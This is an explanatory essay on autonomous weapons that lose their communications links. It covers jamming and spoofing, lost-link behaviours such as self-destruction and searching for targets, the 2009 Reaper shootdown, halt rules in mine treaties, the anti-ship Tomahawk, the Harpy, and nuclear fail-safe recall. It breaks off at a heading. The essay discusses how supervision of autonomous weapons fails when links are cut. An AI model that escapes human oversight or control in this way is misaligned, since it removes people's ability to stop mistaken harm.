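# Autonomous Weapons That Lose Communications, and Rules That Make Them Stop Fighting

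## What a weapon can do when it loses contact with its operators

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The armed drones familiar from Iraq and Afghanistan were different, because a person steered them by radio, watched through their cameras and decided when they fired. That control depended on a radio link, which is easy to lose. Enemies can jam radio, hills and distance can block it, and seawater stops it almost completely. Engineers and commanders therefore have to decide in advance whether an armed machine that loses its link will stop, carry on towards a target that a person has already picked, or look for targets by itself. Specialists disagree about whether armed forces would accept lethal force from a weapon that nobody can reach, and about whether they would accept built-in rules that halt it.

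### How links fail

A remotely operated weapon needs an uplink to receive commands and a downlink to send back video and status reports. An operator who loses the downlink cannot see what the weapon is doing, and one who loses the uplink can watch it but not control it. Engineers call communications degraded when the link is slow, intermittent, falsified or gone.

Jamming is the most common hostile cause of lost contact. The jammer transmits noise on the frequency the weapon is listening to, and it usually has the advantage because it is closer to the weapon than the operator is. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so in open air a drone receives a signal a hundred times stronger from a jammer two kilometres away than from an equally powerful operator's transmitter twenty kilometres away. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency partly offset this advantage. Spoofing,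 the sending of false signals, is subtler. For example, an attacker can imitate a navigation satellite so that the aircraft calculates the wrong position while its instruments show nothing wrong. Otenli (2026) points out in *The vulnerability of autonomous warfare systems* that enemies have good reason to attack radio links, navigation and software, because every operation depends on at least one of these.

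Weapons can also lose contact without any enemy interference. The high frequencies that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so a ridge or the curve of the earth blocks them, and crews then depend on a satellite relay. Under water, seawater absorbs most radio within a short distance. Sound, the usual substitute, takes about ten seconds to cover fifteen kilometres and carries little data. Friendly forces can also interfere with the link. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* describes a drone that lost its uplink while rolling down a runway in Kuwait in September 2020, because another crew had tried to launch a second drone on the same frequency. The first drone turned off the runway and suffered catastrophic damage.

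Long-distance remote piloting developed in unusually favourable conditions. In 2018, the defence reporter Kelsey Atherton called remotely piloted vehicles "an anomaly of open skies", possible because the enemy had no aircraft overhead and did not interfere with the spectrum. Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told Atherton to expect congestion and "probably effective interference by the adversary" on future battlefields. Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, went further in *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023), saying that forces should take it "as a given" that communications will fail in places.

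### From self-destruction to searching for targets

A weapon usually detects a lost link with a timer. If no valid message arrives for a set number of seconds, the software switches to a stored instruction, called the weapon's lost-link behaviour. The timer rarely shows why the link was lost, since a jammer, a mountain and a blown fuse at the base can all stop messages from arriving, so one instruction often has to cover all of these cases.

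Self-destruction is the behaviour least likely to end in an unwanted attack. In February 2009 an electrical failure cut off all communications with a Predator, an armed American drone, near Balad in Iraq. According to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009), the drone then followed a pre-programmed routine, shutting down its engine and entering an unrecoverable spin. Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost an aircraft worth about $4.5 million. This method destroys the machine even when the fault is temporary, and the wreck falls wherever the machine happens to be.

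Returning to base is cheaper when it works. Before or during a flight, the Predator's pilot enters an emergency mission, a preset route that the aircraft should follow if the link drops. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a loss in September 2017 in which the aircraft did not return. About sixteen hours into the mission, and about a minute after a new crew sat down, video and command both failed. Radar controllers and a nearby fighter searched the last known position and the emergency route but found no certain sign of the aircraft. Investigators never learned why the link failed, and nobody found the wreckage. The Washington Post's *Over Afghanistan, drones that vanished without a trace* counted four Predators, all carrying Hellfire missiles, that disappeared after their pilots lost the satellite link.

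A weapon may also wait. A loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that circles over an area before it strikes, can keep circling until its operators regain contact. It needs a further instruction for what to do if its battery or fuel runs out first.

A more dangerous option is for the weapon to continue attacking a target that a person has already chosen. This relies on terminal guidance, which is onboard steering over the last part of the flight. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). By August 2026, 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, described drones that finish their mission after Russian jamming has cut off the operator.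 A person chose the target in such cases, but circumstances can change afterward. If a civilian van pulls up beside the target after the link drops, the operator will not see it, and could not call off the strike even if they did.

In the most extreme case, a weapon out of contact searches for new targets and attacks them. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters without help since the early 1990s. Just Security also describes the Russian V2U, deployed in February 2025, which reportedly selects and attacks targets where jamming rules out radio control, and the Turkish Kargu-2. Some analysts believe the Kargu-2 attacked retreating forces in Libya without any data connection, though its manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed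 at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier, after software identified targets within an area that people had chosen.

There is no sharp line between continuing an attack and searching for targets. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a specific tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches for them one by one, it is arguably still attacking what the commander chose, but it is also determining which vehicles in the area belonged to the original formation, and no person has checked that.

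Engineers call a design fail-safe if a fault or loss of contact results in no attack, and fail-deadly if it causes or permits one. Self-destructing, returning and waiting are fail-safe, at least until the waiting ends. Searching for a target is fail-deadly. Continuing against a target already chosen is also, strictly speaking, fail-deadly, although many officers would consider it much closer to firing an ordinary guided missile.

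### The Reaper shot down in 2009

On 13 September 2009 an MQ-9 Reaper drone carrying Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs was flying a combat mission over Afghanistan when its satellite link to a pilot in the United States failed. The fullest public account is *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, a July 2010 New York Times article by Chivers, Gall and colleagues, based on classified reports that WikiLeaks had released. The pilot tried repeatedly to regain control, but the Reaper flew on towards Tajikistan. According to Christian Fighter Pilot's *US Fighter Shoots Down Friendly*, a blog post that drew on reporting in Aviation Week, the loss of contact should have put the aircraft on an emergency route, most likely back to base.

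Commanders sent an F-15E fighter to shoot down the Reaper before it reached the border. Ground controllers picked an unpopulated area in the north, and the fighter's Sidewinder missile destroyed the Reaper's engine. The link then came back, too late to save the aircraft, and the controllers steered it into a mountainside at about 5:30 a.m.

The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* reported that operators had lost "positive control" of the drone and that a manned aircraft "took proactive measures", meaning it shot the drone down. No civilians were hurt. A spokesman, Captain Frank Hartnett, told Air & Space Magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* that the order to fire came only after the Air Force had tried every option for regaining control. The magazine called it the first time a human pilot had had to shoot down an errant drone. Hartnett told Harwood in *USAF Shoots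 Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* that the Air Force would not speculate about the cause.

The Reaper carried bombs but was unlikely to attack anyone, because it needed a person to choose a target and release a weapon, and the lost link that made it impossible to recall also prevented that. The commanders feared that an armed American aircraft would cross into another country. A drone with the V2U's reported abilities, flying the same course without a link, would have been a far worse problem, and the commanders would have had the same remedy of finding it and shooting it down. The Reaper's link returned moments after the missile struck. If the commanders had waited a little longer, they might have recovered the aircraft or lost it over the border, and they had no way to tell which would happen.

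### Why supervision needs a link

The usual terms for how independently a weapon operates come from American policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type of target, such as a model of tank. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects targets itself, but its operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". People commonly call a weapon fully autonomous if it selects targets and nobody can step in. In public debate, people often make roughly the same distinctions by saying that a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon and "on the loop" of a supervised one.

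These labels describe how a force uses a weapon as well as what the machinery can do. Anduril, an American arms company, marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so in practice the Altius operates as a semi-autonomous weapon. To let it attack without that approval, a force would have to decide to do so and perhaps change a software setting.

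Losing the link affects the categories differently. A semi-autonomous weapon gets no new targets, though it may finish attacking the one it has. An operator-supervised weapon keeps selecting targets, but its operator can no longer stop it. Its software and official category stay the same, but it is an unsupervised weapon until contact returns. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, notes more generally that the degree of autonomy in a system may vary "as it goes in and out of contact with operators". The American definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to intervene even when the weapon fails, and the same glossary lists jamming and communications degradation among the causes of failure. But if the weapon is supervised over a radio link, nobody can intervene during those failures.

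Operators who are beside the weapon don't have this problem. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends warships against missiles, has an automatic mode for attacks too large for a person to handle. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) uses it as an example of human judgement, because a sailor on board decides when to switch that mode on. The same sailor can switch it off, and an enemy can't prevent that by jamming communications.

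Supervision can also weaken before contact is lost completely. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called CODE to develop software for groups of drones working under interference. It told developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits a second back to the human commander. Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, told Atherton that this might allow a snapshot of a military object every other second. Each picture would be about 12 kilobytes, enough for a small, coarse image. A supervisor working from such pictures can stop a mistaken attack only if they can receive a picture, recognise the mistake and get a command back to the weapon in less time than it takes the weapon to go from choosing a target to hitting it. Any delay in the link leaves the supervisor less time to act.

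Some weapons give operators no way to intervene after launch. Horowitz imagines one such weapon, an air-to-air missile that switches on a seeker after launch, finds a target with computer vision and flies at it. In Horowitz's view, human judgement is still present because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator fired. But all of that judgement comes before launch, so losing contact afterwards does not reduce it.

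### Halt rules and stand-down orders

People can stop a weapon in two ways, which public discussion often confuses. A stand-down order is a message telling forces or weapons to stop, and it works only if it arrives. A halt rule is built into the weapon beforehand and makes it stop attacking when a set condition occurs, without any message. The condition might be a timer running out, the weapon crossing a boundary on a map, or the loss of the communications link. Under a 2012 American directive, for instance, if communications were degraded or lost, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms could not engage targets that no operator had previously selected.

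A weapon that has lost contact with its operators can still follow a halt rule, but it cannot receive a stand-down order. *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, an April 2015 essay in Defense One, warned that a malfunctioning or hacked autonomous weapon could keep engaging targets until it ran out of ammunition. A software kill switch is a kind of stand-down order, so it would help only if communications still worked and the system still responded to commands.

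The essay also proposed "human circuit breakers", modeled on the rules that regulators imposed on stock exchanges after the crash of May 2010. The comparison is inexact because a stock-market breaker is a halt rule, which trips automatically when prices fall far enough, while a human breaker depends on a person who notices the fault and can reach the machine. A person beside a ship's gun can stop it, but the operator of a drone whose link is jammed cannot intervene until the link returns.

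Halt rules also have a weakness, because they respond only to conditions that the designers foresaw and that the weapon can detect. A timer set to end an attack after forty minutes will not end it sooner if headquarters learns that the building is a school. Headquarters would have to get a message through to the weapon. Halt rules and messages from operators therefore cover different dangers, and a force that wants to be able to stop its weapons in most circumstances would want both.

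### Three expectations about what forces will accept

One might expect armed forces to reject halt rules because their enemies will jam communications. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive, writes that as the United States prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific "without reliable communications", autonomous weapons are "increasingly critical". Horowitz's essay does not discuss halt rules triggered by a lost link, but its argument suggests that a navy that buys a weapon because it works without communications is unlikely to want one that stops when the link is lost, especially if the enemy can cut the link at will. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, sees the same pressure and fears that battlefield incentives "will completely push aside human targeting".

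Others expect forces to want such rules, because commanders distrust weapons they cannot recall. Hall, a retired Air Force colonel who was an autonomy analyst for the American Joint Staff, argues that if a weapon does not do what it should when it should, forces in the field "will not use the system due to lack of trust". On this view, restraint comes from self-interest, since soldiers will not use a weapon that might attack their own side. Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, likewise holds that the preference for a human on the loop is "more than a normative one". But Hall also says that soldiers may trust either a weapon that a person partly controls or a fully autonomous one that has proved dependable in development and training. Enough good tests could therefore remove the distrust without any halt rule. Hall also expects degraded communications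 to increase the demand for autonomy, which is the main premise of those who think halt rules will fail.

On a more conditional view, acceptance depends on the target, the place and the time. Horowitz also holds a version of this view: the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons working without any loss of human accountability. Software can recognise ships and aircraft more easily than it can tell whether a person is a combatant. An autonomous tank would probably need a good deal of human oversight and a narrow mission, because it would meet every sort of terrain and bystander. Setting the area in advance can partly replace control over the link. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose what to bomb but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Time matters because the information used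 to launch a weapon becomes outdated faster for some targets than for others. Twenty minutes after a sighting, a warship travelling at thirty knots is still within ten nautical miles of where it was seen, and is probably still the only warship there, whereas a view of a street that old is almost no guide to who is there now.

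## Mines, torpedoes and missiles that act alone after launch

The naval mine is one of the oldest weapons that operate out of contact with the people who placed them. A contact mine of the early twentieth century was a buoyant steel case, moored to a weight on the seabed, with soft lead horns on its upper half. When a hull bent a horn, a glass tube inside it broke and released acid, which completed an electric circuit and set off the charge. By then the crew that laid the mine might be a hundred miles away, unable to disarm it if the approaching ship was neutral or the war was over. Officials usually treat mines separately from autonomous weapons, and the American directive on autonomy excludes them. But for more than a century governments have been negotiating rules to make mines stop working, so mines offer the longest record of which such rules states will accept for a weapon that nobody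 can call back.

### The Hague rules of 1907

Both navies mined the waters around Port Arthur in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. The Russian minelayer Yenisei sank on one of its own mines in the first week of the war. Mines that broke loose drifted across shipping lanes and kept killing Chinese fishermen and sailors after the fighting ended.

Two years later, governments meeting at The Hague adopted Convention VIII, on automatic contact mines. In the preamble, reproduced by the U.S. State Department, they conceded that it was "impossible to forbid" these mines and said they wanted to make the sea safer for peaceful shipping. Under Article I, a drifting mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it, a moored mine as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo when it has missed.

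Engineers could meet all three requirements with simple machinery. In a moored mine, the pull of the cable can hold a switch closed, so that the firing circuit is disconnected if the cable breaks. A drifting mine can have a plug that dissolves in seawater and lets the case flood and sink. A torpedo can have a valve that floods it at the end of its run.

The rule for drifting mines is the closest precedent for a modern lost-link rule, because it requires the mines to become harmless within an hour after a person loses control of them. Allowing an hour made the rule easier to accept, since a warship that drops mines in its wake to delay a pursuer needs them to work only for minutes, until the pursuer passes over the spot or turns away.

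Governments accepted much weaker limits on moored mines that stayed in place. They promised only to do their "utmost" to make these mines harmless "within a limited time", without specifying how long. If a navy stopped watching a minefield, it had to warn shipowners where the danger was "as soon as military exigencies permit". That phrase is the convention's only express exception for military necessity, and it applies only to the warning, so a navy could not use it to justify a drifting mine that stayed live all day.

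The exception for states without the technology was wider. Under Article VI, a government whose mines could not yet meet the rules undertook to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. Under Article VII, the convention applied only if every country fighting in the war was a party to it.

That condition was not met in 1914, because Russia was at war from the start and had never signed. Bulgaria, which joined the war in 1915, had signed in 1907 but never ratified, according to *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, an entry in the Dutch treaty register Verdragenbank. The legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the convention has not been strictly applicable in any war since it was written. The convention also covers only mines that a ship has to touch, so it did not cover the magnetic mines Germany began laying in 1939, which explode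 when a steel hull passes nearby.

The world wars are therefore weak evidence about whether navies will obey a halt rule. Minelaying continued, and in 1918 the American and British navies laid about 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway. A navy that fitted the 1907 safety devices may have done so to protect itself, since a loose mine can drift into a friendly harbour. The same study nonetheless finds that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, so the halt rules survived even though the treaty did not apply.

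### Timers for landmines

The next important halt rules came in May 1996, when governments amended Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) covers mines on land but not anti-ship mines. Its strictest provisions apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. Soldiers can deliver thousands of these mines in minutes but record only roughly where they fell.

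Each scattered anti-personnel mine must have a self-destruct mechanism and a backup that disables the mine by using up a part it depends on, such as a battery. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With both mechanisms counted together, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to ten may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 do remain, the backup has to disable 99 percent of them.

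The backup is fail-safe because a battery runs down even if everything else in the mine fails. But the mine still works while the timers are running. A farmer who returns to a field on the tenth day has to rely on the protocol's separate duty to warn civilians, which does not apply if "circumstances do not permit".

The duty to stop working varies with the kind of mine and the way soldiers lay it:

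| Kind of mine | Required halt rule |
|---|---|
| Anti-personnel, scattered from a distance | At least 90% self-destruct within 30 days; at most 1 in 1,000 still working after 120 days |
| Anti-personnel, laid by hand outside a marked area | The same |
| Anti-personnel, laid by hand inside a marked, fenced and monitored area | None, but the force must clear the mines before abandoning the area or hand them to another state's forces that accept the duty |
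| Anti-vehicle, scattered from a distance | Self-destruction or neutralisation, with a backup, "to the extent feasible"; no fixed period |
| Anti-vehicle, laid by hand | None |

In a fenced minefield, guards replace the timer. If an enemy attack drives them out, the protocol releases their side from its duties to guard and clear the field until it regains the ground, so mines with no timer can be left unguarded. The army that captures the area must protect civilians from the mines, but only as far as is feasible.

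Anti-vehicle mines got a weaker rule than anti-personnel mines, even when scattered. They should stop working when they no longer serve the military purpose for which soldiers placed them, which leaves the length of time to the commander. According to the Verdragenbank record, Austria declared on joining that an anti-vehicle mine does not count as anti-personnel merely because it has an anti-handling device, which sets the mine off if someone tampers with it. Such a mine can kill a person on foot and still fall under the weaker rule. In 2006, governments discussed a separate agreement on anti-vehicle mines but did not reach one. A United Nations paper at the time listed "active life", meaning how long a mine may keep working, among the most controversial issues.

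The protocol gave states that lacked the technology better-defined terms than they had in 1907. They could postpone the timer requirements for their older mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in December 1998. In the meantime, they had to minimize their use of these mines, and their scattered mines needed at least one of the two mechanisms. Belarus invoked this clause when it joined in 2004.

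### Armies that wanted mines back

The Ottawa treaty went further and banned all anti-personnel mines, with or without timers. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed it over two days in December 1997. The United States never joined, and American governments have repeatedly changed their minds about how closely to follow it.

The Obama administration barred American forces from using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. In January 2020 the Trump administration cancelled that policy, arguing that the restrictions could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage". In its replacement policy, the Department of Defense still undertook to follow Amended Protocol II. Defence officials told The Washington Times (2020) that an American anti-personnel mine had a 6 in 1 million chance of still being active after its set period. At that rate,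 a field of 10,000 mines would most likely leave none working, compared with the ten that the protocol allows after 120 days. The figure is the Pentagon's own, and mines that land in mud or snow may stay active more often than mines on a test range.

President Biden restored most of the Obama restrictions in June 2022. Two years later he approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the Ukrainians needed things that could "help slow down" the Russian advance. The administration agreed to a second batch twelve days after the first, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The Quaker lobby group FCNL (2021), in a briefing it has since updated, notes that the shipment ended a 32-year pause in American exports and that the mines were "non-persistent", meaning they stop working after a time.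 The administration was willing to send mines of this kind even though it wanted to join the Ottawa treaty.

In December 2025 the second Trump administration dropped the Biden policy as well. The Pentagon's memo described mines as a "force multiplier" that lets American troops delay a larger enemy with fewer people and munitions. The Daily Herald reported that the new policy removes the geographic limits and leaves restrictions to be decided case by case. Successive presidents have disagreed about where troops may lay mines and whether allies may have them, but the United States is still a party to Amended Protocol II, which requires scattered anti-personnel mines to expire after a set time wherever American forces use them.

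Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. Ukraine declared that it had suspended the treaty for the duration of the war. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the other members rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country withdraw during an armed conflict. Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026) reported that by October 2026 Finland was preparing to make a million anti-personnel mines. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) put the combined Finnish and Polish plans at millions of mines.

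*Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes Finland's decision above all to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the war in Ukraine, but also to political changes in Finland and the United States and to Finland's demographic and economic position. Russia never joined the Ottawa treaty, so Finland had given up a weapon that its most likely enemy kept. Landmine Monitor, a survey that Global Rift cites, recorded at least 6,929 deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the highest yearly total since 2020.

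All five countries remain parties to Amended Protocol II. They may again use anti-personnel mines, but a hand-laid mine must either expire or sit inside a marked, fenced and monitored area. The fenced option is attractive to a country that expects an invasion across a known border, because the mines can stay in place for years, but it is also more likely to leave live mines behind if the invasion succeeds. The withdrawals show that states under threat will abandon a ban, but not that they reject a requirement for timers.

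### The Tomahawk that searched for ships

Unlike a mine, which waits for its target, the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, flew out to find one. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt started the programme in the early 1970s, and the missile entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. It carried a 1,000-pound warhead and used a radar seeker at the end of its flight. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article (1992), cruise missiles at the time could not be recalled in flight.

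A ship or submarine firing a Tomahawk could not see a target 250 nautical miles away, so the Navy collected reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders and relayed them to the crew. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog post based largely on the naval historian Norman Friedman, says that the Navy cut the delay in these reports from several hours to usually less than one. The missile then took about half an hour to arrive. If the report was an hour old at launch, a warship moving at 30 knots could travel 45 nautical miles before the missile arrived, so it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 6,400 square nautical miles.

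The Navy tried to deal with this by planning routes that would bring the enemy ship into the seeker's view while keeping merchant ships out of it. The missile also flew a search pattern over the target's likely location, which used so much fuel that its effective range fell from 450 nautical miles to about 250. A receiver on board could detect the type of radar that the intended target carried, but only if the enemy had it switched on.

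In one simulation in the 1980s, 17 of 139 missiles, or 12 percent, hit the intended ship. The Navy had wanted 90 percent to do so. Another 53 missiles hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships, and the remaining 61 hit nothing.

A familiar account is that the Navy then gave up the missile because it feared sinking the wrong ship, and good evidence supports part of it. GAO's *Cruise Missiles* (1995) records that Navy officials told congressional auditors they had reduced the missile's role because it was not well suited to coastal waters crowded with "both combatant and noncombatant ships".

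However, fear alone is a poor explanation, because the Navy knew about the problem before it fielded the missile. In 1981, GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* warned that identifying distant ships was an especially weak part of the targeting system. It also found that nobody had officially approved the need for the missile and that the threat it was meant to counter was relatively low. The Navy deployed it anyway and kept it for roughly a decade.

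The Navy had designed the missile to attack Soviet warships in the open ocean, where a missile that hit the wrong ship would often still damage the Soviet fleet. By the early 1990s that fleet was gone, and the likely place of battle was the Persian Gulf, where the other ships near a target were likely to be tankers and fishing boats. Using the missile now offered much less military benefit, and a mistake was more likely to kill neutral sailors.

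The Navy also had more use for Tomahawks as land-attack missiles. These had done well against Iraq in 1991, and by 1995 the Navy planned to rebuild its anti-ship Tomahawks into a newer model. American forces fired more than 200 land-attack missiles in the Kosovo war of 1999. Lewis reported afterwards that the Navy would convert 200 anti-ship Tomahawks from storage to refill its stocks, since the production line had partly closed. Fear of hitting neutrals helped to end the anti-ship missile's use, along with its poor accuracy, the loss of its main target and the demand for land-attack missiles.

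The Navy has since returned to the idea of an anti-ship Tomahawk. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, described a plan to add an anti-ship capability to the Block IV Tomahawk from 2017, and the Department of Defense listed the Maritime Strike Tomahawk as an active programme in December 2023. Operators can give the Block IV a new target in flight through a two-way satellite link, which addresses the old problem of outdated target positions while the link works.

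### Why Israel kept the Harpy

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars, also searches for its own targets, but it was not abandoned. Israel Aerospace Industries developed it in the 1980s and sold it to several countries, including China, India, South Korea and Turkey. The United States objected in 2004, when China sent its Harpys back to Israel for work. American officials objected to China owning the weapon, because they were worried about attacks on Taiwan and on American forces, and not to the weapon choosing its own targets.

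The Harpy has an easier task than the anti-ship Tomahawk had. It looks for the signal of an air-defence radar, which civilians have little reason to transmit, whereas a ship's radar echo may come from a destroyer or a freighter. Many air-defence radars also stay in one place for hours or longer, so information about where to search goes out of date slowly. The Harpy can circle until a radar switches on. If the crew keeps the radar off to avoid attack, the Harpy has still served its purpose because the radar is not watching for aircraft, while an anti-ship missile that finds no ship has usually achieved nothing.

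These advantages reduce the danger to civilians but don't remove it. A radar may stand beside a hospital, which a seeker that recognises only the radar's signal cannot detect. The seeker might also attack a friendly radar that uses similar signals. Israel and its customers accepted those risks because the weapon had an obvious use against dense air defences, which remained a threat after the Cold War. The American Navy no longer faced the fleet that its missile was meant to fight. Two weapons are too few to separate the effects of military need and easier identification, but both favoured the Harpy.

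### What made a halt rule acceptable

Governments accepted the mine rules mainly because they gave up little military advantage by doing so. A torpedo that has missed is no longer useful to the navy that fired it, and a mine that has broken loose no longer guards the channel where it was laid, so making them harmless sacrifices almost nothing in combat. Scattered anti-personnel mines are mainly useful for blocking an enemy's movement over days or weeks, which a 30-day limit allows. Governments accepted weaker rules for weapons that stay useful for longer. They set no deadline for moored mines in 1907, exempted fenced minefields in 1996, and left the lifetime of anti-vehicle mines largely to commanders.

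Militaries also have reason to limit how long mines stay active because mines endanger their own side. An army that scatters mines in front of an advancing enemy may want to cross the same ground a month later, and a timer reduces the clearing it must do first. The loss of the Yenisei shows that navies in 1907 faced this danger too, although the delegates gave the safety of peaceful shipping as their reason for limits. A military can adopt limits for its own safety without any agreement with the enemy. But this motive supports only limits that leave the weapon working while troops need it, and in 2020 American officials invoked the safety of their troops to loosen the restrictions on mines.

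Reciprocity seems to matter most when a rule takes away a useful weapon. The negotiators of 1907 insisted on reciprocity, and their convention failed to apply in the first large war that followed. Finland and its neighbours gave up anti-personnel mines although Russia did not, and they left the ban once they thought they might have to fight Russia. Rules requiring timers have held up better under the same pressure. An army whose mines expire after a month is at little disadvantage against an enemy whose mines last for years, provided it can lay more.

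A rule that halts a drone when its link fails would be harder to accept on all these grounds, even though drafts of a treaty on autonomous weapons now contain self-destruct clauses. An enemy could trigger the rule by jamming the drone's link when the drone is most useful, whereas it cannot speed up a landmine's timer. The 1907 rule for drifting mines suggests a partial answer, because it let a weapon keep working for a limited time after its crew lost control of it. If a drone could continue for ten minutes after losing its link before it had to stop, an enemy would gain less by jamming it, but nobody could call off a mistake during those ten minutes.

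## Nuclear weapons: locks, recall and orders that may not arrive

An enemy who can jam a drone may also be able to cut a nuclear force off from its government by killing the leaders or destroying their transmitters. Governments have worked on this problem since the 1950s. Mine negotiators agreed on halt rules that gave up little in combat, but governments could not solve the nuclear problem that way. A nuclear force that stops working when it loses contact with its government is useless in the war it is supposed to deter, and one that keeps working might start that war by mistake.

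Nuclear weapons should always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the conflict between these requirements the always/never dilemma. His *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), a statement to a Senate committee, explains why a measure that helps with one requirement often harms the other. If a president lets generals launch on their own authority, an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a confused general could start a nuclear war. A lock that needs a code from Washington stops the confused general, but it also stops a loyal one if Washington has been destroyed. Feaver therefore distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent", meaning that it cannot retaliate even when the country wants it to. Enemies who expect a system to fail impotent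 have a reason to strike first.

Some safeguards avoid most of this trade-off because they need no message. American warheads carry sensors that block detonation unless they detect the spin, acceleration and changes in altitude of a real delivery. The sensors prevent a warhead that falls off a truck from exploding, but allow one on its way to a target to work with or without radio contact. Safeguards that depend on a person's decision are harder to design because someone has to transmit that decision.

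### Bombers that turned back

In the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, feared that a Soviet attack would destroy them on the ground. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, written in 1958 for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed marginal early warning, slow decisions and a lack of authority to launch the bombers on alert as problems. Its solution was a procedure called "Fail Safe". Crews would take off on a warning and fly towards their targets, but turn back at a set point unless they received a "go" word.

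Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described the procedure to the public. The turning point varied with every mission, and a crew that received the order to proceed still had to check it several times. During an exercise called Head Start, from September to December 1958, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew continuously from a base in Maine. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, headquarters sent the crews frequent messages that needed no answer, while a different message would have committed them to combat. Crews that kept hearing the routine messages also knew that their receivers worked.

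The procedure was a halt rule triggered by loss of contact. In Air Force tests, the "go" word reached 95 percent of the aircraft. At that rate, five of every hundred bombers would have turned back in a real war. If the crews had instead been under orders to continue unless headquarters recalled them, the same failure rate would have sent five of every hundred on to the Soviet Union after a false alarm. The tests took place in peacetime, and an attack on the transmitters would have turned back many more bombers.

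The Air Force accepted this drawback because the fail-safe rule made its bombers more likely to survive an attack, which is the "always" side of the dilemma. A president could hardly let armed bombers take off on an uncertain radar warning if only a recall message could stop them. With the turning point in place, bombers launched by mistake would turn back without a recall, having wasted fuel and a night's sleep, so commanders could ask for permission to launch early. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a memorandum from the Air Force's main research contractor, also called positive signals "essential to avoid war by accident or miscalculation" as weapons multiplied and spread.

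The protection ended once a crew received the order to proceed. After that, only a stand-down order recalling the bombers could stop the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* instructed that commander, in the event of retaliation, to alert "manned" forces that they might be recalled before reaching the target area. There was no such instruction for missiles, which had no crew to turn them around.

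### Locks on weapons in Europe

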